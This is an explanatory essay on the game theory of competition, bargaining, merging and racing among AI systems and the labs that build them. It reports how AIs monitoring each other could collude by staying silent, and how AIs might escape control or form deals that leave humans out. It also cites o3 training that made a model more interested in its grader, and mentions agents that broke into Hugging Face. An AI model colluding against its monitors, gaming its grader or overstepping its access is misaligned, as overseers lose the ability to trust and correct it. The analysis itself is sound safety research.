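One reader complained that Hanson had misunderstood Alexander, who was objecting to incentives that leave everybody worse off, not to competition itself. That's a fair description of Alexander's fish farm example, but his example of the rats who gave up art is about competition, and Hanson's reply addresses the rats.

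Accelerationists go further and want technology to advance as fast as possible. They point out that delay also harms people, such as those who die of a disease that faster research would have cured. Many also think numerous competing AIs would be safer than a few controlled by a government or a giant company. Some regard the growth of intelligence and energy use as good in itself, and don't much mind whether biological creatures take part. This last view doesn't address the worry that competition will displace human values, because it amounts to preferring values close to those of Carlsmith's locusts.

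### From plankton to friendship

Beren Millidge thinks that competition among AIs might produce values that people would recognise. Millidge began a talk in San Diego in December 2025 with the example of plankton, which exist in a great many kinds even though they compete about as hard as anything on Earth. The ocean is much the same from place to place, so one might have expected a single super-plankton to replace all the others.

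Millidge gives several reasons for this. An organism has a limited supply of energy, so it can't be the best at everything. Getting better at any one thing usually brings smaller and smaller returns. And each new species creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it.

The most important reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's success depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very numerous, other species do well by specialising in exploiting or resisting it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge compares this to politics, where people band together against anyone who is taking over.

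Suppose one kind of AI has a fitness of 1.2 − 0.4p, where p is its share of the population, and every other kind has a fitness of 1. When its share is 10 per cent, its fitness is 1.16, and the share rises to 11.4 per cent in the next generation. When its share is 90 per cent, its fitness is 0.84, and the share falls to 88.3 per cent. Its share eventually settles at half, so neither side dies out.

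This works only if a variant loses its advantage as it becomes common. When players of the prisoner's dilemma meet at random, defectors keep their advantage however common they become. Diversity is also not enough to preserve what people care about, since plankton are diverse but make no art. Millidge accepts that plankton presumably have no values, and so turns to animals that do.

In this argument, cooperation is a very good way for groups to compete, provided they can deal with cheats. Millidge argues that many human feelings come from this. Affection and friendship help people support each other in trouble. Anger makes people punish those who break agreements, and envy makes them resist anybody who is becoming too powerful. Play and curiosity help people learn. Pets clearly have versions of many of these feelings, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so it might appear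 among AIs too.

On this account, moral ideas such as honour, duty and charity come later. Working out whether a particular theft would benefit the thief takes time and effort, so societies teach a general rule against stealing, and each generation refines the rules it inherits. Millidge regards liberalism as a particularly successful example, because it lets people who disagree about almost everything work together. Language models learn these ideas from human writing, so they start with a good understanding of them.

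Suppose that stealing would benefit an agent in only one situation out of 100, and would then gain it 10 units of resources. If examining each situation used 1 unit, the agent would use 100 units to gain 10, so it would do much better to follow a rule of never stealing. But if better computers reduced the resources needed to examine a situation to 0.01 units, the agent would use only 1 unit to gain 10, and the rule would no longer be worth following.

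### What the argument needs

Millidge says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and lists features of AIs that might upset them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AIs might differ from people |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can band together against a bully | One AI may become much more powerful than the rest |
| Gains from working together | Partners have something to offer each other | An AI that wants only paperclips for ever may have little to trade with one that wants only staplers |
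| Cheating that is possible but controllable | Many values exist to discourage it | AIs may be able to read one another's minds, which would leave no room for cheating |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs may remember everything |
| Good communication | Agents can make agreements | AIs may transfer thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | General rules are cheaper than judging each case | AIs may be able to calculate exactly when to cheat |

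As with the coalition Hendrycks proposes, a power gap prevents cooperation only if one AI is stronger than all the others combined. Long lives could help by giving AIs more to lose from cheating, but an AI could also pursue a single goal forever and want nothing else a partner could provide. AIs might also merge, and much of game theory would then no longer apply, since it assumes the players stay separate.

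Several of these differences would make AIs better at cooperating than people. With perfect memories and minds open to inspection, they might hardly ever betray one another. But they would have no need for honour, loyalty or anger at cheats, and Millidge expects many human values to disappear in such a world. AIs with enough computing power might cooperate just as reliably by calculating each time that cooperation was the best move. So even if Millidge is right that competition leads to cooperation, the values that support cooperation among people could be lost.

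### Would it be friendship, and would it include us?

One reader of the published talk distinguished between caring about a friend for the friend's own sake and being friendly because it is useful. People can be friendly because it is useful either out of habit or after careful calculation, but the reader saw little difference between the two, because people drop useful habits as soon as they stop being useful. The reader had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when somebody suggested a better one. Similarly, an AI that was loyal out of habit would still betray its allies, just a little later than an AI that calculated every move.

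This is a serious problem for the idea that values are learned rules. Human friendship is more robust because people don't normally treat it as a rule for getting ahead. Genes can't encode case by case when a friend will be useful, and ancestors who simply cared about their friends did well. Training might similarly lead AIs to care about others, if models that really care score better than models that only act as though they do. But the experiments on o3 suggest that training can instead make a model more interested in its grader.

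Another reader doubted that competition would recreate human feelings in AIs. Evolution could have produced clever, sociable animals whose instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. If so, AIs might find ways of living together that mean nothing to us.

AIs might also cooperate with each other and leave people out. One reader compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but which nobody cares about for their own sake, so a world containing only corporations would be a dead one. Another pointed out that people developed kindness mainly towards others of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Hendrycks makes a similar point about reciprocity, and nothing in the talk answers it. Equal power is one of Millidge's conditions, and people would not meet it in a world of superintelligences.

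Alexander hoped that spare resources, or slack, would protect the things people value. Millidge argues that slack mostly lets values drift at random, usually towards things that nobody wants. The reader with the calendar agreed, but denied that competition was any better, because no natural force reliably produces goodness. (Carlsmith calls this outlook "deep atheism".)

Millidge accepts most of this, saying in the discussion that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't always. Cooperation may be a common outcome, but it needn't include humans or lead to values we would call good. In the talk itself, Millidge allows that AIs might keep joining together until only a singleton remained.

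Millidge admits to having no good answers, but tentatively advises developers to align as many AIs as possible, so that most would want to band together against the dangerous ones. These AIs could have different values as long as they were all committed to treating people decently. People might also connect their brains to computers to keep up. A coalition of AIs would protect people only if its members already cared about them, so developers would have to instil that concern before competition began, and it would have to survive the competition.

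## The case that superintelligences would bargain

If two AIs each care only about how much they end up with, and fighting would destroy part of what they both want, both can do better by agreeing on a split instead of going to war. This argument requires only that they dislike waste and are clever enough to avoid it, not that they develop friendship, honour or any other value that people would recognise.

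### What a war is worth

States keep fighting wars even though wars are expensive and both sides usually know it. The political scientist James Fearon built a simple model of this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Suppose A and B both want a stock of resources worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of taking everything, and the war costs each side 10. On average, A gets 50 from fighting (0.6 × 100 − 10) and B gets 30 (0.4 × 100 − 10). Both therefore do better than war under any split that gives A more than 50 and leaves B more than 30, which means A's share must be between 50 and 70. In general, if A wins with probability p and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, both prefer a deal to war when A's fraction of the prize is between p − c_A and p + c_B.

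Both sides in this example expect to gain from a war, but both should still prefer a deal, because a deal saves the 20 that the war would destroy. The common explanation for war, that both sides expected to gain from it, is therefore incomplete.

The deal needn't be fair. If A had a 95 per cent chance of winning, B's expected payoff from a war would be −5, so it should accept even a deal that gave it nothing.

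### Why rational rivals might still fight

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A thinks its chance of winning is 80 per cent, it won't accept less than 70. If B thinks A's chance is only 40 per cent, B won't accept less than 50, and no split satisfies both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan knew much more than Russia about how well the Japanese army would fight. Fearon points out that the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about this, and that explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

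Superintelligences might partly escape this problem. Fully rational agents with the same information should agree about the odds of victory, so they only need a safe way to share what they know. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, describes privacy-preserving methods that let outsiders check whether an AI meets a standard without learning how it works. Similar methods might let two AIs combine their military secrets and learn only those odds, provided neither could enter false data.

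Better information doesn't always bring peace, though. Powell (2006) observes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted. Long wars are also hard to blame on ignorance, because the two sides usually know each other well after a few years of fighting. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

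A harder problem is that one side may have a reason to break the deal. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated interaction doesn't solve this problem, because the victim is dead and can't retaliate.

Suppose A and B are contesting a prize worth 100, and a war would cause each side losses of 10, whoever wins. A would win 75 per cent of the time if it attacked first, but only 45 per cent of the time if B did. A can expect 65 from a surprise attack, so it won't settle for less. B can expect 45 from one, so it won't let A have more than 55. Both would still prefer a 60–40 split to an open war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. If A's chances were instead 65 per cent when it attacked first and 55 per cent when B did, any split that gave A between 55 and 65 would hold. Peace is stable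 only if the difference between A's two chances of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, is smaller than the two sides' combined losses from war.

Fearon doubts that this advantage has often been large enough to cause a war between states by itself. It could be much larger between AIs if a cyberattack could disable a rival's computers before the rival noticed. The Foresight Institute adds that anybody who thinks a rival AI is about to take over the world has a reason to attack first, even if no AI could take over.

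Changes in power can also prevent a deal. Suppose the prize is 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes whatever is left. A's chance of winning is 30 per cent this year but will be 80 per cent from next year. If B fights now, it can expect 690 (0.7 × 1,000, minus the 10 it loses by fighting). If B waits, it can expect only 170 from a war next year (0.2 × 900 − 10), so A will offer it no more than that. Even if A gives B the entire prize this year, B ends up with 270. B therefore attacks now. Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 70 every year, but nobody could make A honour it once A was strong.

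Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power undermine bargaining in all these situations, and also when rivals bargain over things that are themselves a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights. A data centre would be a similar source of strength for AIs, since whoever gains one can demand more the next time. Superintelligence could make such shifts much faster than any that states have dealt with. A rising power can sometimes keep the peace by giving away some of its new strength. For example, an AI that had designed a much better chip might give its rival half of the first batch.

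Even a stable peace takes resources to maintain. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would take more resources than trying once to eliminate it. This could matter a great deal to AIs, which might have to guard against each other for millions of years if they don't fight.

Some prizes are also hard to divide. For example, two AIs can't both be a singleton. Fearon finds this the weakest explanation for war, because rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. A lottery could give A the same 60 per cent chance of ruling as a war would, without the destruction. But the loser could still fight instead of giving up power, so Powell treats indivisible prizes as another case in which rivals can't bind themselves to a deal.

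Superintelligences could probably work around indivisible prizes and might work around secrecy. Avoiding war would therefore depend mainly on whether they could make promises they could not break.

### Programs that can read each other

Software can let a rival read the instructions that will determine its behaviour, which people can't do. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other before it moves. One possible program is "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect".

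If both players submit this program, the two texts match, so both cooperate and each gets 3, using the same payoffs as before. If one player switched to any other program, the texts would no longer match, so the opponent would defect and the switcher would get at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they meet only once and neither cares about the other.

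The weakness is that one extra space in the code is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed a more tolerant program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Against a program that always defects, it finds no proof and defects too, so no opponent can exploit it.

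When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this circularity. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the claim. Take the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If it has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the claim true. By the theorem, the claim therefore has a proof, and with enough computing time both FairBots find it and cooperate. This works even if different people wrote the two programs in different programming languages.

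Conditional promises of this kind would also let the trade in caps go ahead. Rose's AI could promise to send the red cap if Bill's AI had promised to send the blue one, and each could check the other's code before sending its cap.

But a program equilibrium can be very unfair. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself, which is 1 in this game. For example, both programs might specify that B always cooperates while A defects half the time. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5, and B does better by accepting this than by provoking A into defecting every time.

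Code is also hard to read reliably. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the most successful entries ignored it. Language models read code much more reliably. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers had scrambled all the names in the code.

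That accuracy could be enough for conditional cooperators to do better than defectors. Suppose each conditional cooperator judges its opponent correctly with probability r, cooperates if it thinks the opponent is another conditional cooperator, and otherwise defects. It averages 1 + 3r − r² points against another conditional cooperator, while a program that always defects averages 5 − 4r against a conditional cooperator. The conditional cooperator scores higher when r is above about 0.63, and at 0.88 the averages are about 2.9 and 1.5. But nobody wrote the 239 programs to fool a reader, and a superintelligence planning to cheat would design its code to do so.

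Applying this to superintelligences raises further difficulties. Today's AIs are enormous networks of numbers, and proving anything about how one will behave is much harder than proving it about a few lines of code. Each AI must also be sure that the code it has read is the code its rival is running, and that the rival won't rewrite itself later. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also notes that revealing a strategy or source code may be impractical.

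Superintelligences may be able to cooperate with only partial knowledge of each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that know only some things about their opponents, as an AI might know that another came from the same company. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, the more the programs knew about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain. More cooperation also emerged when successful programs spread at their rivals' expense.

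### One agent with two goals

Rivals could also merge. They would build a joint agent that pursued both of their goals, hand everything over to it and shut themselves down, so neither would be left to break the deal. In the ten-year example, a joint agent built this year could use 30 per cent of the prize for A's goals and 70 per cent for B's every year, even though A could otherwise have demanded more later.

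The joint agent's instructions need some care, because weighting each party's goal by its bargaining power can leave the weaker party with nothing. One reader of Millidge's talk suggested that an AI that wants paperclips, with 99 per cent of the bargaining power, could merge with one that wants staples to form a mind that cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples. Suppose this mind has 100 tonnes of steel and tries to maximise 0.99 × (tonnes of paperclips) + 0.01 × (tonnes of staples). Each tonne of paperclips adds 0.99 to its score and each tonne of staples adds only 0.01, so it makes 100 tonnes of paperclips and no staples. The staple AI would have had no good reason to join.

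Counting the objects instead of weighing them wouldn't solve this. If a staple needed less than a ninety-ninth of the steel in a paperclip, the joint agent would make only staples, which would be just as bad for the side that wants paperclips.

The simplest solution is to divide the steel in advance, with 99 tonnes for paperclips and 1 for staples. The weights can produce the same split if each extra tonne of something is worth less than the one before, but the result depends on how quickly the value of an extra tonne falls. If total value rises with the logarithm of the amount, the joint agent chooses exactly that split. If it rises with the square root, the joint agent makes only about 10 kilograms of staples.

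Merging can help the AIs keep a bargain, but they still have to agree on the shares and get through the merger safely. If A hands over its weapons first, B might keep its own, and whoever builds the joint agent could hide a preference in it. The AIs could build it together and check each other's work, but they would again face the problem of reading code that somebody may have designed to deceive them.

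Millidge compares such mergers to the rise of multicellular life, when single cells joined to form much larger creatures. In this account, the difficulty of getting people to serve an empire limits its size. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer a province has to worry that the general will want to replace him. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact, so it might grow far larger than any empire. Its parts could specialise, as liver cells do, because they would no longer have to survive alone.

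Bodies also get cancer, when some cells multiply in ways that harm the body, and Millidge expects very large minds to need defences against something similar. Distance would also slow their thinking. A mind the size of the Earth could think about as fast as a person, but one spread around a star might need minutes for each thought. Other stars are years away even at the speed of light, so to settle one, the mind would have to send a successor and hope that the successor's goals didn't drift.

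The comparison to an animal's cells fits an AI that expands by copying itself better than it fits a merger of rival AIs. Nearly all of those cells descend from one fertilised egg and share its genes, so there is little conflict between them. Paperclip and staple AIs are more like slime mould cells, another of Millidge's examples, which come together to reproduce and then separate.

### Many powers and voluntary exchange

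The Foresight Institute hopes that the AIs will stay separate. *Welcome New Players* argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because it combines the knowledge of billions of people and institutions that want different things. People don't have to agree on what is good as long as they can refuse a deal, because then each deal that goes ahead should benefit everyone who takes part.

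On this view, we should add AIs to the existing system of exchange and use them to keep each other in check. The model for this is the United States Constitution, whose framers didn't trust anyone to govern well and so set institutions against one another. They accepted slower government because their main aim was to avoid tyranny. An AI that wanted more resources, or wanted to stay switched on, wouldn't be dangerous if it could get what it wanted only through willing partners.

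Having many AIs would also make attacks less attractive. If ten AIs each hold one unit of resources and one of them conquers a neighbour without losses, it has two units and faces eight others that now have a reason to unite against it. Like Hendrycks's coalition, this protection fails if one AI becomes too powerful, as the Foresight Institute accepts.

Much of the argument depends on exchange being voluntary. The Foresight Institute wants to make theft and force very difficult through better computer security and mutual surveillance. If that worked, most of the problems Fearon describes would disappear, but preventing theft and force is the hardest part of the plan. Voluntary exchange also protects only people whose consent the traders need, which may not include people whose land a deal uses up.

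### Racing to commit first

An agent that can make unbreakable promises can also make unbreakable threats. In the first example, any split that gives A between 50 and 70 beats war for both sides, so they have 20 to argue over. Suppose A locks itself into a program that will fight unless it gets 69. B's best response is to accept the remaining 31, because a war would leave it with only 30. But if B commits first, it can demand 49 and leave A with 51. If both commit before they learn the other's choice, they go to war, because their demands add up to 118 and there is only 100 to divide.

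*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this a "commitment race", a term from Kokotajlo (2019). Greater intelligence doesn't clearly help, because an agent that stops to think may find that its rival has already committed. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), agents can make irrevocable commitments that depend on one another's strategies, and they settle the whole conflict when they commit.

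B can protect itself by being less rigid. Suppose B regards 60–40 as fair and lets everyone know that if A demands 69, B will agree only half the time and otherwise fight. Demanding 69 then gets A 59.5 on average (half of 69 plus half of the 50 it gets from fighting), slightly less than the 60 it could have had by asking for a fair share. A has no reason to be greedy, and if it is greedy anyway, they avoid war half the time. This works best if the two sides have similar ideas of what is fair. If A sincerely thinks it deserves 69, they may still fight.

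The race could also reduce human control. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments are credible only if no human can cancel them, which gives governments a reason to put AIs in charge of their weapons. Nobody could then withdraw a commitment made by mistake.

### Agents that want the war

Fearon's result doesn't hold for those who enjoy fighting "for its own sake". Suppose A values the fight itself at 35. Its expected payoff from war rises from 50 to 85, but B still won't let A have more than 70, so no split is acceptable to both. An AI with locust-like values might fit this exception if it loved building and using weapons.

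Few agents need be so eager to fight that they would refuse to bargain, because the aggressor would have to value the war more than everything both sides would lose in it. But an army might build an AI to be eager to fight, and selection could favour that eagerness if the AIs that won wars were the ones that got copied.

Timing also matters, because a bargain protects the values that the AIs have when they make it. If the first AIs able to make binding deals appear only after many generations of competition, they may bargain very efficiently for whatever values have survived.

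### Deals that leave people out

In Fearon's model, how much each side gets depends largely on how well it would do in a war. People who couldn't fight a superintelligence would have no bargaining power of this kind, although AIs might have other reasons to trade with them. Programs that read each other's code would put people at a further disadvantage. A person has no source code for FairBot to read, so FairBot couldn't prove that the person would cooperate, and it would defect.

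Cooperating unconditionally might not help. Barasz and colleagues considered it a flaw in FairBot that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could easily gain by defecting. To correct this, they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits any program that cooperates unconditionally.

AIs could also use these methods to escape human control. Some safety plans have AIs check one another's work and report anything suspicious. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this can create a prisoner's dilemma between the AIs, in which each is tempted to report the other but both do better if both keep quiet. When AIs cooperate in this game, they are colluding against the people who rely on them, and in the experiments greater transparency made that more common. The Foresight Institute, which is otherwise hopeful about AIs that can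 read each other, warns that these AIs might "out-cooperate" humans by making commitments we can't match.

Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling how much AIs can learn about one another. But AIs that couldn't inspect each other would also find it harder to rule out a surprise attack, so a measure that protected human oversight could make war between AIs more likely. People might be able to inspect AIs that can't inspect each other, but they would have to understand what they were reading or rely on another AI to explain it.

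## Whether racing developers choose unsafe AI

Whether superintelligences end up bargaining or fighting, a lot depends on which AIs human developers build first, while they are racing one another.

Game theory doesn't clearly support the common assumption that racing developers will skip safety work. Whether they do depends on how much speed they gain by cutting corners, how likely a disaster is and, above all, who suffers if there is one.

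### A short race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers who must complete a fixed number of steps to win a large prize. A safe developer takes one step per round. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and takes s steps per round but, with probability p, suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that finish together split it. Over time, developers tend to copy those that earn more.

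They also earn a little in each round from their existing products, but in a short race the prize is much larger than this income. Suppose the prize, divided by the number of rounds in a safe race, is 100. Two safe developers then average 50 each per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize but reach it s times as fast, so they average 50s(1 − p) each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one always finishes first and averages 100s(1 − p), while the safe one gets none of the prize.

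Both developers do better if both are safe when 50 is more than 50s(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/s.

But safety may fail to spread even when it would be better for both developers. Suppose half of all developers are safe, half are unsafe, and each meets a random rival. A safe developer gets 50 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so it averages 25. An unsafe developer averages 75s(1 − p) across the two kinds of rival. Safe developers earn more, and so attract more imitators, only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

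If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. They divide races into three zones:

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 and 0 | Innovation: unsafe work spreads, and both gain from it |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 and 0 | Dilemma: unsafe work spreads, and both lose by it |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 and 0 | Compliance: safe work spreads, and both gain from it |

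At 60 per cent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 75 per cent, an unsafe developer would average only 37.5 against a safe rival, so a developer that was sure its rival was safe would have no reason to cut corners. But a safe developer gets nothing if its rival turns out to be unsafe, and in a population split evenly between the two, unsafe developers still do slightly better, averaging 28 against 25.

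Matching a rival's behaviour doesn't help much in a short race. If a developer starts safe and turns unsafe only after its rival does, the rival keeps the lead it gained in the first round. Adding competitors makes things worse, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five developers, the second threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while the first stays at 0.33.

### Can recklessness be good for everyone?

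In the innovation zone, regulators would make all developers poorer by forcing them to be safe. This result depends on two assumptions that fit superintelligence badly.

One assumption is that finishing sooner is valuable in itself. Han and colleagues average each developer's payoff over the rounds it takes to finish, which makes sense for a firm that can move straight on to another race of the same kind. But the race to superintelligence might happen only once. If developers cared about their total winnings rather than the average per round, two unsafe developers would get the same prize as two safe ones but with a risk of losing it, so they would be worse off at any level of risk. Recalculating with total winnings eliminates the innovation zone, and the dilemma zone then runs from 0 to 67 per cent.

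The other assumption, that disasters harm only developers, matters more. "Social welfare" in this model is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone who isn't racing. At a 20 per cent risk, each developer gains 10 when both are unsafe. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by more than 50 in the same units, their expected loss would exceed that gain, and a superintelligence that escaped control would harm them by far more than 50.

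Han and colleagues also consider disasters that destroy some or all of a safe competitor's earnings as well as the unsafe developer's. In a short race this changes neither threshold, because a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one has no prize for the disaster to destroy.

In a long race, the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more. Suppose two developers share an income of 4 each round, precautions cost each safe developer 1, and nobody inspects their work. Two safe developers get 1 each and two unsafe ones get 2(1 − p) each, where p is the risk from unsafe work, so both do better working unsafely if the risk is below 50 per cent. But developers that start safe and then copy their rival do well, since losing the first round hardly matters, and they outcompete unsafe developers once the risk passes 25 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, developers therefore take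 precautions even though both would earn more without them.

This reversed dilemma results largely from an oddity in the formulas. A developer that switches to unsafe work to match its rival gets the benefits of that work but runs no risk of disaster. If it ran the same risk as its rival, safety would spread only when that risk was above 50 per cent, and the excess caution would disappear.

### When a disaster hits every racer

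*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of catastrophe, however large, may not make developers cautious, because misaligned AI would harm the winner and the losers alike. Suppose a rival is about to launch an AI with a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. A developer that drops out of the race still faces that risk and gives up the prize. If it launches an equally dangerous AI first, the risk is no greater and it might win.

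The best-known model of a shared disaster is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first AI. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing.

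Suppose there are n teams, skill can fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and no team knows even its own skill. A team that gives up a little safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But giving up that safety also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when the safety level s equals μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety.

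With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose full safety, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If those five teams minded losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the chance would fall to 20 per cent. Making rivals less hostile, for example through shared projects, could therefore make disaster much less likely.

More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With the same values of μ and e, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

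| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If every team's skill is public, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 has to keep its safety level at or below 0.3. Otherwise the second team could cut its own safety, overtake the leader and still have some chance of building an AI that works.

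*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. It models two firms that can change speed at any time. The risk of disaster rises as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of a safety threshold, which advances steadily as safety research improves. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see what the other is doing, it can respond when the other speeds up, and this can keep both of them slow. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so speeding up becomes more attractive.

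The results differ because the models time the teams' choices differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, so it can use information only to work out how much risk it needs to take. Real laboratories watch one another and adjust, so the newer model is more realistic on this point.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, while at middling risk they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. The risk needed to deter racing can be alarmingly high. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if they raced and by 5 per cent if they kept pace with safety. In the simplest version of the model, where the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the firms together earn more by racing unless the chance of disaster is above 15 per cent a year. Firms that cared only about profit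 would therefore accept a 14 per cent annual chance of catastrophe, but they would slow down at a much lower risk if they also counted what everyone else would lose.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much harm this neglect might do in a scenario with three laboratories. When they race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. At the pace that is best for them jointly, the same progress takes 69 months and the probability is 4.1 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed, so these figures aren't forecasts.

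The model is more useful for separating two reasons laboratories hurry. Each hopes to beat the others to the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed adds. The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest for the prize depends on which reason Gan removes first, but it averages about 65 per cent. In a version where racing carries a 25 per cent risk, the figure is 44 per cent.

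Developers may race even when they expect the result to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect to lose on balance from reaching AGI, because none can stop the others by dropping out.

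### A miniature race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of the race and published the results in July 2026. The main analysis covers 172 pairs recruited online. Each player ran a company, and in every round a safe move took it forward 1 step while an unsafe move took it forward 1.5. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

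Only a winner risked losing everything. The probability was the share of its moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance: that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90 per cent than with 60 per cent, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, would influence how often they made unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. Players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later.

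The rules may help explain why the higher maximum made no difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize instead of half. That move carries a 10 per cent chance of losing everything if the maximum is 90 and about 7 per cent if it is 60, so edging ahead was a good gamble in both groups.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe move. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This supports the idea that carelessness spreads from one developer to another, and that care might spread too. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In the type of regression they had planned beforehand, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

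The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks, the idea behind the paper's title, is even weaker, and it also comes from an exploratory analysis. In the most detailed regressions, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development after a round in which both had been safe, but the result was significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 otherwise). In simpler regressions, the relationship was, if anything, the reverse. The hypothesis is reasonable to test in another experiment, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to base policy on.

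Also, the players could harm only themselves. Someone who gambles with £2 might be more careful with other people's lives, or less careful if others would suffer the consequences.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its AI development without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company was preparing for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring needed roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and reported "great cost and delays" from tighter security.

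Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping. By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. According to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also discussed a pause coordinated with other laboratories, though rivals might be hard to persuade.

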